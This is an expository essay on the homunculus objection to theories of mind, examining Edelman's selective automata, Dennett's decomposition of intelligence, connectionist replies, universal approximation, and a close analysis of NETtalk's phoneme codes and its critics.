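At first, every part of Darwin III's visual field connects to the motor cells for every direction of eye movement, so the eye wanders. If a movement brings an object to the centre of the retina, the connections that contributed to it become stronger. If not, they tend to weaken. Suppose an object appears on the left, the eye can jump in four directions, and the chance of each jump is proportional to the strength of its connection, initially 1. (These numbers are invented, and the real model has far more connections.) A jump to the left succeeds and adds 0.5 to its connection,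 so the chance of jumping left next time rises from 1 in 4 to 1.5 in 4.5, or a third. A jump to the right then fails and takes 0.5 from its connection, so the chance of jumping left becomes 1.5 in 4. After enough experience, the eye jumps to an object that enters its field of view and follows it. The arm learns to reach for objects in much the same way.

Darwin III sorts objects using two subsystems, Darwin and Wallace, named after the discoverers of natural selection. Darwin responds to local details, such as line segments at particular angles, and gives each object its own pattern of response. Wallace uses the arm to trace an object's outline. Its responses depend little on the length or orientation of lines, so they are similar for related shapes. Reentrant connections join the two subsystems at their higher levels, and with repetition Darwin's responses to members of the same class become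 more alike.

In one experiment the researchers gave Darwin III eight trials with each of 55 objects. It separated the objects that were both striped and bumpy from the rest, and showed the division by flailing its arm. It had no names for the two classes. Edelman reports that no two versions of Darwin III behave identically, but that their behaviour tends to converge in directions their values favour. Their behaviour did not converge when the value networks were removed.

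Verschure described a much simpler robot that illustrates a similar point. It has collision sensors, a target sensor and a range finder, which measures the distance to nearby surfaces. It also has two fixed reflexes: it backs off and turns away when it hits something, and it turns towards a target when it detects one. At first the range finder has no influence on movement. But when the robot hits a wall, the readings typical of a nearby wall occur together with the collision reflex, and a version of Hebb's rule strengthens the connection between them. Eventually these readings make the robot turn before it hits anything, although nobody has told it which readings indicate a wall.

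### Are built-in values a supplier?

Darwin III's preference for seeing over not seeing comes from its values rather than from learning. Reeke and Edelman acknowledge this, writing that the same networks can do different tasks depending on what the researchers, "acting as external agents of 'evolution'", decide should count as adaptive.

Darwin III's value system needs very little information, though. It only has to register activity at the centre of the retina, which a simple detector can do without any information about what or where the object is. A teacher who trained the eye by correcting its errors would need to know the right movement for every position of the object. An animal could evolve such a detector by natural selection, without anything that understands vision having to design it. Verschure's collision reflex supplies more, because it produces the correct response itself and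 leaves the robot to learn when to make it, but it relies on a bump sensor and doesn't require a homunculus.

The designers built in more than values. Reeke and Edelman say that Wallace generalises before it has learned anything, because of the features it correlates, and that its categories depend on which features those are. They also chose detectors suited to line drawings. Much of the sorting of shapes into classes, which the theory was supposed to explain, therefore comes from the designers' choices. Reeke and Edelman compare these choices to the specialised sense organs that each species has evolved. This is a fair reply, but it traces some of the categories to the animal's ancestors rather than to its own experience. Verschure had said that cognitivists were forced into the same position about symbols. Edelman's innate detectors and values are much simpler than a stock of innate symbols,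 so he has less to explain, but the difference is one of degree.

Edelman also concedes that designing the network and its environment together could have unintentionally biased Darwin III. Partly for this reason, his group built NOMAD, a wheeled device a metre high with a camera and an electrically conductive snout, controlled by a simulated nervous system called Darwin IV. NOMAD learned to sort real blocks by how much light they reflected, using value signals it received through its snout when it touched them. If the researchers cut the value circuits, it did not sort the blocks. Using a real environment removes one source of bias, but the designers still decided which contacts would count as good.

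A connectionist modeller could also claim to stand in for evolution in some of her work, but not in labelling examples. Although evolution can produce an eye or a reflex, it cannot attach the word "horse" to each horse that a particular child sees. Edelman's objection is therefore strongest against networks that learn from a labelled answer for every example, and much weaker against those whose targets come from the data, as in next-word prediction.

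### Is selection different from learning by error?

The rule for Darwin III's eye looks like this in simplified form:

change in w = η V a y

Here V is positive after a good outcome and negative after a bad one, and a and y are the activities of the sending and receiving cells. The error rule for a logistic unit also multiplies a few numbers together, but it uses the miss, t − y, in place of V. A network with 100 output units needs 100 values of the target t for every example, which together specify what it should have done. V is a single number that measures only how well things went, so the network has to find better actions by trying them. The two signals require their supplier to know different things, but both can be used to train a network, so this difference doesn't separate brains from networks. Machine-learning researchers would call the eye's rule a form of reinforcement learning,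 even though Reeke and Edelman say their theory does without "reinforced learning".

The word "selection" suggests a further contrast, and Reeke and Edelman say that in selective systems experience chooses among units without altering their functional properties. Their own automata don't quite fit this description. What a group in Darwin III responds to depends on the strengths of its connections, and learning changes those strengths both within and between groups. A connectionist network with random starting weights also begins with varied units, some of which turn out to be more useful than others.

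Astro Calisi makes a simpler objection in *Gerald Edelman*. If a technician examined a trained automaton and built an exact copy, the copy would behave the same way without having undergone selection. Calisi infers that selection may explain how a system came to be organised, but not how that organisation produces its behaviour. He is right about behaviour, but history still matters to the homunculus charge, which is partly about where a system's categories came from. The copy's categories came from the original's experience, which the technician passed on without needing to understand it.

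### Crick's attack and the replies

Francis Crick published a critique of Edelman's theory, "Neural Edelmanism", in 1989. According to Edelman's own summary, quoted in Fehlinger's *A Spring-Powered Theory of Consciousness (5 of 6)* (2000), Crick saw little evidence for neuronal groups, held that the idea of interacting maps didn't require selection among groups, and could find no worthwhile comparison between natural selection and brain development.

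Edelman had some evidence for groups of neurons. When Gray and Singer showed a moving bar to a cat, neighbouring neurons in its visual cortex fired in step, at about 40 cycles a second, for as long as the bar was present. In monkeys, the brain's maps of the body's surface shift after a nerve injury, but their borders stay only one or two cells wide, even though the incoming fibres spread much further. If neurons changed one by one, the borders should look more mixed. These findings show that neighbouring neurons cooperate, but not that experience selects them in groups. Edelman's definition of a group was also loose. He had written that all the cells in a cortical group express the same receptive field, meaning that they respond to stimulation of the same area, but when a reviewer questioned him, he said he meant similar fields.

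Edelman replied that critics of his comparison with natural selection, including Crick, had misunderstood what selection is. For Reeke and Edelman, a selective system needs only a varied stock of units, many encounters with the environment, and a way of amplifying the units that do well. Brains may well meet that definition, but so, more or less, does a connectionist network. Natural selection can also build new adaptations over generations because successful organisms leave copies with new variations, whereas strengthening a connection makes no copies. Crick therefore seems right that the comparison adds little, although the case for value systems does not depend on it.

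Critics also objected to reentry. Crick remarked in 1994 that it is hard to find a pathway in the brain that is not reentrant, which makes reentry a poor explanation of anything in particular. According to Fehlinger, Daniel Dennett thought reentry was just feedback and Edelman's model was a neural network after all. Edelman had defined feedback narrowly, as the correction of errors through a single channel. But the signals that Elman's word-predicting network fed back to itself didn't correct errors either, so reentry in this sense doesn't distinguish brains from connectionist models.

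The most awkward fact for Edelman was that Darwin III ran on a computer. He had written that neurons don't compute an algorithm, just as lions and antelopes don't compute the equations that describe the sizes of their populations. Patton and Parisi reply that, at the level of electrical impulses, a computer doesn't compute either. Saying that it follows an algorithm describes the orderly process by which it solves a problem, and one can describe a brain the same way. They grant that computational neuroscientists had largely left open the question of where the brain gets its algorithms, and that Edelman was right to press it. But his own answer was a network with rules for changing its connections, which they call "a computational procedure like any other". Clancey adds that Edelman used "computer" to mean a machine that follows a procedure specified in advance, as if that were the only kind.

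Reeke and Edelman reply that they programmed the computer to simulate neurons but did not program what the neurons would be for. This distinction is sound, and it answers the charge that their model relies on a programmer who wrote the animal's behaviour. Connectionists can make the same reply, since they program the rule for changing weights but not the functions that hidden units acquire through training.

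## The connectionist reply that no inner agent is needed

Connectionists can answer the homunculus charge by pointing out that their networks contain no homunculus. Daniel Dennett answers more boldly that theorists can posit any number of homunculi, provided that each is less intelligent than the system it helps to explain and that the simplest have no intelligence at all.

### Dividing the homunculus

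In *Brainstorms* (1978), Dennett presents the problem as an argument that psychology is impossible. To explain complex human behaviour, a psychologist has to posit internal representations. But a representation represents something only to a user who can understand it and has goals to use it for. Such a user is a homunculus, and a psychology with homunculi is circular or leads to a regress. Dennett calls this Hume's Problem, after David Hume, who tried to do without the user by proposing that ideas trigger one another by association. Dennett thinks this couldn't have worked, and that nobody had any idea how to do better until AI researchers wrote programs that use their own stored data.

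The argument's weak point is its assumption that the user needs all the abilities of the whole person. Dennett objects only to a homunculus that has every ability it was brought in to explain. An AI programmer starts with a whole ability and divides it among subsystems with narrower jobs, then divides those jobs in turn until each is as simple as picking the larger of two numbers.

His example is a program that understands questions in English, which has to recognise questions, distinguish subjects from predicates and ignore irrelevant ways of parsing a sentence. A much smaller version, with invented details, shows how the division ends. The program holds records such as "Ann phone Bob", and someone types "Did Ann phone Bob?" One part checks whether the sentence is a question, another works out who did what to whom, and another looks for a matching record. Simple arithmetic is enough for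 each of these jobs, although they sound like work for a person. The first part only has to examine the last character. Computers commonly store a question mark as the number 63, so this part subtracts 63 from the stored number and checks whether the result is zero. If the program accepts only questions of this form, the second part can count spaces, because the second word is always the subject, the third the verb and the fourth the object. The third part compares these words with each record letter by letter, again by subtracting and checking for zero, and the machine prints "Yes" if every letter matches. A simple circuit can subtract without knowing anything about Ann, telephones or questions.

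The strategy fails if some job can't be divided in this way. Suppose the program must also handle "Did Ann see the man with the telescope?", where either Ann or the man might have the telescope. The programmer could draw a box labelled "choose the sensible reading", but choosing the sensible reading requires much of the understanding she set out to explain. Until she can divide that job too, her theory has what Dennett calls "undischarged homunculi".

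Dennett requires the smallest parts in a theory to do only jobs that need no intelligence. He connects this condition with Church's thesis, roughly the claim that a Turing machine can compute anything a person could compute by following a definite procedure. He takes it that a Turing machine could do any job that needs no intelligence, so a theory whose smallest parts had jobs too difficult for a Turing machine would still rely on unexplained intelligence. He admits that Church's thesis is unprovable but considers it very reasonable.

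Dennett also claims that if a program works, we can be certain that no homunculi remain. This is true only of what the program actually does, which may be less than it appears to do. SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd, moved imaginary blocks and answered questions about its actions. When someone kept asking it why it had done things, it eventually replied, "Because you asked me to". Dennett points out that Winograd had given it this whole sentence to print at such moments. A child who gave that answer could also have said "Because you told me to" or, on another occasion, "Because I felt like it", but SHRDLU could not, because the understanding of requests was Winograd's. A system can therefore give a convincing explanation of its own action that comes from outside the system.

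Dennett's approach also offers an answer to Keil's complaint that David Marr never said who receives the visual system's description of objects. The description goes to later stages of processing, which can be simpler because earlier stages have done some of the work. Dennett describes this as a trade-off. A later stage must be sophisticated to use the raw pattern of light on the retina, but it can be very simple if it receives a more interpreted signal, such as one that occurs only when something is about to hit the animal. However, a part that can respond only to that signal can't do much else.

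One might object that such signals aren't real representations, since nothing in the system understands them as a person understands a map. Dennett replies that psychology may then not need real representations, because "pseudo-representations" work just as well. This seems to answer the regress, though it doesn't explain what makes a state represent one thing rather than another.

Nizami, in *Reductionism ad absurdum*, denies that Dennett can reduce the homunculus. On Nizami's view, neuroscientists stand in for implied homunculi in the brain that examine incoming trains of nerve impulses. This is a reasonable warning about theories that stop once an experimenter has decoded the impulses. It has less force against a theory that also explains which mechanism the impulses affect next, and how.

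### No executive and no rulebook

In *Mother Nature versus the Walking Encyclopedia*, Dennett (1989) concedes that programs designed from the top down have too much intelligence in the design of their lower levels, a point he takes from Douglas Hofstadter. The designer of such a program plans a job for every part, which requires detailed foresight about the problems the system will meet. Natural selection has no foresight, and Dennett expects learning to work in a similar way, recruiting parts that were not originally for anything. Connectionist networks appealed to him because training can recruit hidden units in this way.

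In *Parallel Distributed Processing*, Rumelhart and McClelland (1986) also deny that a central executive oversees the flow of processing. The brain doesn't seem to work like a conventional program in which nothing happens unless a main routine calls for it. They cite the Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria, who found that many parts of the cortex contribute to an ability such as reading and that no single part is indispensable. Some ability generally remains even after massive damage to the frontal lobes, the region most often associated with executive functions.

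This evidence suggests that control is spread out, but that does not mean there is no controller. Rumelhart and McClelland themselves say that the frontal lobes help people change strategies and hold back impulsive responses, which sound like executive functions. A better argument is that a network can reach a decision without a part dedicated to making it.

Suppose the middle letter of a handwritten "THE" is so badly formed that it could be an H or an A. (The numbers here are invented.) One unit stands for H and another for A. The shape of the letter gives each unit 0.5, and the neighbouring letters, which make a familiar word only with an H, give the H unit another 0.2. Each unit also loses 0.8 times the other's activation, and neither can fall below zero. Both start at 0.5, and they update in turn:

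| Round | H unit | A unit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0 |

After that nothing changes. The network has settled on H without a third unit comparing the two candidates. The units reach the same result if they update simultaneously, so the order of updating doesn't explain it.

Rumelhart and McClelland call this process relaxation and believe it is the brain's main way of computing. They think the brain does many things at once partly because neurons work on a scale of milliseconds, about a million times slower than the computer components of the time. People perceive things and retrieve memories within a few hundred milliseconds, so the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. An executive that called its subroutines one at a time could do little in so few steps.

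The network needs no rulebook either. In *The Architecture of Mind*, Rumelhart says that a network's knowledge is built into the processor and directly determines what it does, so no separate processor has to interpret it. In the animal classifier, for example, the knowledge that hooves count in favour of "horse" is a positive weight. The weight multiplies an activation, and no part of the network looks it up. This avoids Ryle's regress, because the network does not first consider a rule and then apply it. But it also makes self-explanation harder, because the network has no stored sentence that it could print to report the rule it has just used, as a program with written rules could. It would have to learn to describe its own knowledge, and learning to classify animals doesn't teach it that.

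Rumelhart's claim that "there is no executive or other overseer" is about how the units process their inputs. His framework also includes a learning rule, and some versions of it require a target from a teacher. He also says modellers typically begin by specifying what the units represent. So he has removed the inner controller and the inner reader, but in many of these networks a modeller still supplies the categories.

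In *Competition in the brain*, Dennett (2008) still thinks his 1978 account was basically right but regrets the words "committee" and "machine". A committee suggests an orderly bureaucracy, whereas he had come to believe that neurons compete for energy, raw materials and influence. He thought he had stopped dividing the homunculus at least one step too early, because a neuron is a little agent with needs, though no more conscious than a yeast cell. A computer's parts receive all the power they need, so they run no risks, and Dennett suspects that this explains the common intuition that a computer could never care about anything. If he is right, Haugeland's doubt about whether machines can care would be a doubt about how present computers distribute power and processing time, which engineers could in principle change. His account of neurons is speculative, but the reply to the homunculus charge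 doesn't depend on it, because the division into simpler parts succeeds as long as the smallest parts need no intelligence.

### Symbols as approximate descriptions

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejects another possible objection, that a network works only because it carries out a symbolic program, as a computer's circuits do. He notes that a beginner in physics consciously applies rules learned in words, while an expert often sees the answer at once. He proposes that intuition works at a "subconceptual" level, below that of the concepts we consciously use, whereas cognitive scientists had traditionally assumed that the expert unconsciously applies rules like the beginner's.

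On this hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a complex pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. In the past-tense network, the pattern for "go" consists of fine-grained features of sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". Exact laws hold only for the individual units and weights, so any description in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise. The rule "add -ed" describes much of what the past-tense network does, but the network doesn't use the rule, and only the weights explain exactly when its behaviour departs from the rule. Classical mechanics similarly approximates quantum mechanics. It predicts the path of a cricket ball extremely well but fails for an electron in an atom.

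Rumelhart and McClelland likewise treat rules as approximate descriptions of what many units do together. They compare this with the hardness of a diamond, which no single carbon atom has. To explain that hardness, one has to know what carbon atoms are like and how they line up. They consider the higher-level description real and useful, but not a replacement for an account of the interactions beneath it.

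Smolensky says his view would be defeated if a symbolic program gave an exact and complete account of behaviour at the level of concepts, because the network would then be merely one way of implementing that program. The fact that most networks run on ordinary computers doesn't help his opponents, since the symbols in those programs stand for activations and weights, not concepts.

In an example from Dennett, statistical analysis of a network's hidden units reveals one that is always on when the subject is dogs, and a researcher might call it the network's symbol for "dog". If the researcher disables this unit, the network still recognises dogs almost as well as before, because other units, whose activity seemed to be mere noise, also contribute. If the researcher instead keeps the "dog" unit and disables the seemingly noisy ones, the network stops working. Dennett doesn't say which network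 he has in mind, and how widely the pattern holds is an empirical question. Where it does hold, correctly identifying what a unit responds to doesn't reveal how the network works.

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn defend the classical view. They say that both sides posit mental representations, but that only the classical side is committed to a "language of thought", in which representations have parts that combine as words do. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin later argued that thinking must have such a structure, because any creature that can think that the girl loves John can also think that John loves the girl. Dennett finds this obviously false, because we would readily say that some animals think a lion wants to eat them, but we have no reason to believe they could think that they want to eat the lion. He suggests that much of this regularity in human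 thought comes from language, a recent invention added to older kinds of cognition. If so, people's ability to reason with symbols doesn't show that symbols underlie everything else they do.

If Smolensky is right, nothing in the network has to read its symbols, because the symbols exist only in a researcher's description of it. But any explanation in familiar concepts will then leave something out. Smolensky acknowledged that it was far from clear whether networks were powerful enough for high-level tasks, and that a substantial test of the approach was probably at least a decade away. Language models have since removed most of the doubt about power, but it is still an open question whether human intuition works as he proposed.

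### Does a working network explain anything?

In *Networks and Theories* (1991), Michael McCloskey argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories, though they may help researchers develop theories. To see the problem, suppose a stranger delivered a sealed box that read words aloud exactly as people do, with the same hesitations and mistakes. We would have an impressive machine but no theory of reading, and opening the box wouldn't help much if it contained only a long list of weights.

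According to an older account of reading aloud, people use general rules for regular words and a separate procedure to look up exceptions such as "yacht" and "colonel" individually. In 1989, Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland presented a network with one hidden layer and no word list or pronunciation rules. It reproduced some of the behaviour that researchers had taken as evidence for two procedures. This undermines the inference from that behaviour to two procedures, but it does not show that people have only one. To conclude that, we would need to know what the network had learned and which of its properties mattered. The results might depend on the number of hidden units, the activation function or the way the modellers coded letters and sounds, none of which is part of the hypothesis they wanted to test.

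Dennett had made a similar point about AI programs: a modeller has to say which parts of a program correspond to something in the mind. Some parts may not, just as the gears in eighteenth-century brass models of the solar system do not represent anything in the sky. Someone who didn't know this about the gears would learn bad astronomy from the model. A modeller can usually identify the relevant parts of a hand-built program because she put them there, but she may first have to find out what the parts of a trained network do.

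One reply is that a trained network is useful in the same way as an animal model. A biologist studying a disease experiments on mice because she can do things to them that she can't do to people. She uses the results to develop a theory of the disease, but she doesn't think the mouse itself is that theory. Researchers can do even more with a network. They can record every activation, disable any unit, or retrain the network on different examples. Their methods for this work are much better now than they were in 1991.

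This is a good reply, but it accepts McCloskey's main point, since the theory still has to come from studying the network. The comparison also has a weakness, because networks don't share an ancestor with humans. Mice and humans inherited much of their biology from a common ancestor, which gives us some reason to expect findings in one to hold for the other. Rumelhart and McClelland say that their models are at best coarse approximations to the brain and include some mechanisms that nobody has found there. So researchers have to establish the resemblance separately, for instance by checking whether the network and people learn things in the same order or make similar errors after damage.

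Seidenberg also defended connectionist models by using Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory systematically describes the phenomena in one area, as the account that proposes two ways of reading does. An explanatory theory derives such phenomena from more general principles. On this view, the explanation is in principles that apply to many tasks, such as distributed patterns and gradual changes in weights, and a particular network shows what follows from them. Goldsmith (1998) uses the distinction against a later critic, Christopher Green, and thinks that Green was asking for a descriptive theory.

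General principles explain a result only if they could have led to a different one. Thomas and McClelland (2008) report that some theorists regard connectionist networks as a kind of statistical model used for "universal function approximation". This refers to a theorem that George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989 in slightly different versions. Take any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region, and any margin of error ε greater than zero. Then there is a network with a single layer of logistic hidden units, and an output unit that simply adds up what reaches it, whose output F satisfies

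|F(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in the region.

A simple case shows why this is plausible. Suppose a network has to compute x² for inputs between 0 and 1, and has ten hidden step units, each connected to the output by a weight of 0.1. If the thresholds are set so that the first unit comes on when x² reaches 0.05, the second when it reaches 0.15, and so on up to 0.95, the output rises in ten steps from 0 to 1 and is never more than 0.05 away from x². The same method with a hundred units and weights of 0.01 keeps the error within 0.005. Logistic units with very large input weights behave almost like step units, so they can approximate x² in nearly the same way.

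The theorem makes a network's success weaker evidence that it explains human performance. If some network can match almost any pattern of inputs and outputs, we should expect one to match human performance whether or not people work like networks. A finite list is even easier to match. To reproduce the verbs that the past-tense network learned, for example, a network needs only one hidden unit per verb, which comes on only for that verb, provided that no two verbs have the same input pattern. Such a network would be a lookup table, and we could infer nothing from it about how children learn.

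But the theorem shows only what some network could do, not that a network of a given size will find the right weights through training or respond sensibly to new inputs. For example, the network for x² gives 1 when the input is 3, though the right answer is 9. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a network of modest size, trained on roughly what children hear, will make children's mistakes on verbs it hasn't met. If a network does make them, that is better evidence than success on the training examples, so Steven Pinker and Alan Prince were right to ask how the past-tense network did on unfamiliar verbs. Symbolic accounts face the same problem, because a symbolic program can also reproduce any finite list of answers.

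Dennett concluded more modestly from a working program that a mechanism can have the ability in question. The theorem does not affect this conclusion, which is enough for the reply to the homunculus charge, provided that the ability is the network's own. However, the person who set those ten thresholds had to know how to square a number.

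## NETtalk and the categories supplied by its designers

NETtalk, a network from the 1980s, learned to pronounce English text. Its weights came from training, but its designers chose how to encode letters and sounds, and they published the code for every sound. This makes NETtalk a good test of the charge that a network's categories come from the people who built it, because anyone can look up which distinctions the codes already contained.

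### How NETtalk turned letters into sounds

*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes a network that receives seven letters at a time and has to produce the sound of the middle one. When the "c" in "a cat" is in the middle, the right answer is the sound k. The text then moves along by one letter. The three letters on each side provide context, which English spelling often requires. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave", for example, but short in "have". If a letter adds no sound of its own, the right answer is a hyphen, so "phone" becomes "f-on-".

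Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, 26 for the letters of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, and only one of the 29 is on at a time. The resulting 203 input units connect to 80 hidden units, which connect to 26 output units. The network therefore has 203 × 80 + 80 × 26 = 18,320 connections, and an adjustable threshold for each of the 309 units brings the total to 18,629 weights.

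Five of the output units mark stress and syllable boundaries. Most of the other 21 stand for features of how a speaker makes a sound. In the code for the b in "bet", for example, the units for "voiced" (the vocal cords vibrate), "labial" (the lips are involved) and "stop" (the air is blocked) are on. The network's output seldom matches a code exactly, so a program compares it with the codes for all the phonemes, the elementary sounds of speech, and picks the phoneme whose code makes the smallest angle with the output. DECtalk, a commercial speech synthesiser, then converts the result to speech.

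Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained the network by back-propagation, starting from small random weights. Their first text was a transcript of 1,024 words spoken by a first-grade child. Early on, the network gave the same vowel for every vowel and the same consonant for every consonant, which sounded like babbling. After ten passes through the text its speech was understandable, and after 50 it got 95 per cent of the phonemes right. On the next 439 words from the same child, without further training, it got 78 per cent right.

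Verschure reports these figures as percentages of words, which makes the network sound better than it was. If errors on different letters were independent, a network that got 95 per cent of letters right would pronounce only about 77 per cent of five-letter words correctly (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). With 78 per cent of letters right, it would pronounce only about 29 per cent of such words correctly.

In another experiment, a network with 120 hidden units reached 98 per cent accuracy on the 1,000 most common English words, many of them irregular. A network with no hidden units levelled off at 82 per cent, so most of the task needs no hidden representation, given these codes for letters and sounds. The 120-unit network then got 77 per cent of the phonemes right on a dictionary of 20,012 words, and 90 per cent after five passes through it.

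The networks had not simply memorised the dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg estimated from the effects of random damage that each weight needs only about four bits of precision. The standard network with 80 hidden units therefore holds about 80,000 bits, whereas the dictionary takes up nearly two million.

To find out what the hidden units were doing, NETtalk's designers listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" with k, and calculated each hidden unit's average activation for each pairing. This gave 79 patterns of 80 numbers. They grouped the most similar patterns, then repeatedly merged the most similar groups. The last two groups to merge were the vowels and the consonants, which had separated completely. Two more networks with different random starting weights ended up with completely different weights but much the same groups.

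### Who separated the vowels from the consonants?

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and Terrence Sejnowski use this result in *Neural Representation and Neural Computation* (1990) to argue that the trained network's organisation is not programmed into it but "is found by the network". They admit that the designers imposed an organisation on the input and output layers, but say that the network had to create new representations between those layers.

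The same essay compares the language of thought to an old theory of reproduction, in which each sperm contains a tiny, complete human being that only has to grow. Biologists found that sperm do contain structure, but that DNA looks nothing like a person. Churchland and Sejnowski expect the processes underlying thought to look just as unlike sentences. Verschure objects, in effect, that NETtalk's categories were there from the start, like the tiny human in the sperm, because the codes for the sounds already separated vowels from consonants.

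Verschure rearranged the published codes into separate lists of 17 vowels and 34 consonants. Only eight of the 24 features occurred in both lists, and usually just one or two codes in one of the lists had the shared feature. "Voiced", for example, occurs in 21 consonants and one vowel. He concluded that the network had merely separated patterns that were already different and grouped those that were already similar. He added that any introductory book on phonetics describes vowels and consonants by different sets of features, so the designers could have found the distinction by inspecting their own codes.

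His count is misleading, though, because it treats two names for one unit as two features. According to Sejnowski and Rosenberg's appendix, the unit for "labial" in consonants is also the unit for "front 1" in vowels, and the same goes for the five other positions in the mouth. These rows from Verschure's lists show the effect, with the shared unit in the third column:

| Sound | Class | Position unit | Other features |
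|---|---|---|---|
| vowel in "Pete" | vowel | front 1 / labial | high, tensed |
| b in "bet" | consonant | front 1 / labial | voiced, stop |
| vowel in "bake" | vowel | front 2 / dental | medium, tensed |
| l in "let" | consonant | front 2 / dental | voiced, liquid |
| a in "father" | vowel | central 2 / palatal | low, tensed |
| r in "red" | consonant | central 2 / palatal | voiced, liquid |

Verschure also counts "unvoiced", but it has no unit of its own because it just means that the "voiced" unit is off. By this reference's count, 17 units describe the phonemes, and nine of them are used for both classes.

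Despite this, the three units for vowel height (high, medium and low) support Verschure's case. At least one of them is on for each of his 17 vowels, but for only one of his 34 consonants, and he has probably misclassified that one. The appendix illustrates its symbol with the word "logic", and Verschure takes the symbol to stand for the "c", but its code is high and front, which fits the "i" much better. If he has put a vowel on the wrong list, a single step unit connected to the three height units could sort every sound in the lists correctly.

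The stress units also support his view, though he doesn't mention them. The designers gave vowels a code for the strength of the stress, and gave other letters an arrow pointing towards the stressed part of the syllable. In their later word list, the code for "pizza" is > 1 < > 0, with numbers for the two vowels and arrows for the other letters. So in nearly every word, the targets explicitly marked which letters were vowels. Performance on stress was almost perfect after five passes, which may help explain why the distinction between vowels and consonants appeared so early.

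The codes also help to explain the network's mistakes, in which it often replaced one sound with a similar one. It commonly confused the "th" in "thesis" with the "th" in "these". The codes for these sounds differ only in the "voiced" unit, and the angle between them is about 35 degrees, compared with about 71 degrees between the codes for b and the vowel in "Pete". A small error in the output is therefore much more likely to turn one "th" into the other than to turn a consonant into a vowel.

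Verschure is right about the main division, but his argument doesn't account for everything the researchers found. The patterns for vowels grouped by letter, so all the sounds of "a" were close together even though their output codes differ. The patterns for consonants grouped more by sound. Neither the letter codes nor the sound codes specify this difference, which presumably reflects English spelling, where one vowel letter often has many sounds. The network learned it from the examples, and there is no sign that the designers had it in mind when they chose the codes. Churchland and Sejnowski would have had a stronger case if they had relied on this result instead of the one that looked most impressive.

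A fairer test of their claim would give every phoneme its own output unit, as some later models of reading did, and leave out the stress units. All the phoneme codes would then be equally different from one another. If vowels and consonants still separated in the hidden layer, the separation would have to come from how English words are spelled.

### What the designers admitted

Verschure quotes Sejnowski and Rosenberg as saying that the network started out without considerable "innate" knowledge in the form of input and output representations chosen by the experimenters, and he objects that it had a great deal. But "without" is probably a misprint for "with", because the sentence continues, "but with no knowledge specific for English", and that "but" makes sense only if the network did start with considerable innate knowledge. If it is a misprint, Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already conceded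 Verschure's point, and were claiming only that the same network could have learned any language with the same letters and phonemes.

They also said that NETtalk was too simple to model well how people learn to read. Children learn to talk first, so new readers already know the sounds of their language. This partly justifies the output codes, since a model of reading may reasonably start with what a new reader knows. But if the codes are justified this way, NETtalk cannot be used to show where the distinction between vowels and consonants comes from.

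The examples also took a lot of human work. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1988), in *NetTalk Corpus*, estimate that creating and testing the word list took about 250 hours. The network needs exactly one symbol for each letter, but English letters and sounds don't always match one to one. A dictionary gives "eighth" a t sound followed by a "th", but no letter clearly corresponds to the t, so they left it out. The letter "x" often stands for two sounds, so they invented single symbols for combinations such as ks and gz. The designers therefore divided speech into units and matched them to letters for NETtalk, and those tasks are much of what makes reading hard to explain.

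### Hidden units that don't echo the labels

Verschure thinks that researchers can find categories in the hidden units only if the designers have put them into the task. As a contrast, he cites a network that Paul Gorman and Sejnowski built in 1988 to distinguish metal cylinders from rocks by their sonar echoes. Its inputs recorded the strength of the echo at different frequencies, and its two output units gave (1, 0) for a cylinder and (0, 1) for a rock. According to Verschure, it was 99.8 per cent accurate with 24 hidden units. But these units were not clearly divided into rock detectors and cylinder detectors. Gorman and Sejnowski reported that one unit could encode several features and "even multiple strategies simultaneously".

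Verschure concludes "no symbols, no subsymbols". He argues that no symbols could emerge in the hidden layer because the echoes, unlike letters, didn't come divided into symbolic features. This result is some evidence that NETtalk's neat groups depended on its codes, but it counts against his further claim that such models only reproduce the regularities their designers put in. The designers supplied the categories "rock" and "cylinder", but the hidden units did something more complicated than repeat them. Nobody had a name for what the units encoded, but the network could hardly have been so accurate if they had learned no distinctions.

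Churchland and Sejnowski describe a better example, a network by Sidney Lehky and Sejnowski that works out the curvature of a surface from its shading. The designers chose both the inputs, which imitated cells early in the visual pathway, and the targets, which were the direction and amount of curvature. After training, many hidden units responded best to bars and edges at particular angles, like cells that neuroscientists had found in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys. The designers had not built this preference into the hidden units, and they had trained the network to measure curvature rather than to find edges.

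The example also shows how a researcher can mislabel what a network has learned. Neuroscientists commonly assumed that cells that respond to bars and edges detect the boundaries of objects. In this network, units with the same responses helped measure the curvature of surfaces between the boundaries. Churchland and Sejnowski conclude that to tell what a unit does, one must look at where its signals go and what they do there, as well as the inputs that activate it.

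### A memory for three nephews

Some philosophers might accept that NETtalk's designers supplied its codes but still say that a network stores knowledge in its weights in a way that is nothing like a list of symbols. Paul Churchland and, separately, William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon had made claims of this kind. Verschure replied with a small memory for Donald Duck, in which eight units, each at either +1 or −1, represent his three nephews. For Louie, the first four units are at +1 and the last four at −1. Dewey's pattern alternates in pairs, starting with two units at +1. Huey's alternates unit by unit, also starting with +1.

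Every unit connects to every unit, including itself. Verschure presented the three patterns in turn 150 times, while a learning rule adjusted the weights so that the units came to reproduce each pattern. He then looked for the eigenvectors of the weights. An eigenvector is a pattern that the weights return unchanged except for its size, and the factor by which its size changes is its eigenvalue. He found three with eigenvalues that were not practically zero, and they matched the three nephews' patterns almost exactly, with every number within 0.01 of +1 or −1. Louie's pattern came back with all its signs reversed, which makes no difference to an eigenvector. He concluded that the weights contained exactly what the designer had put in.

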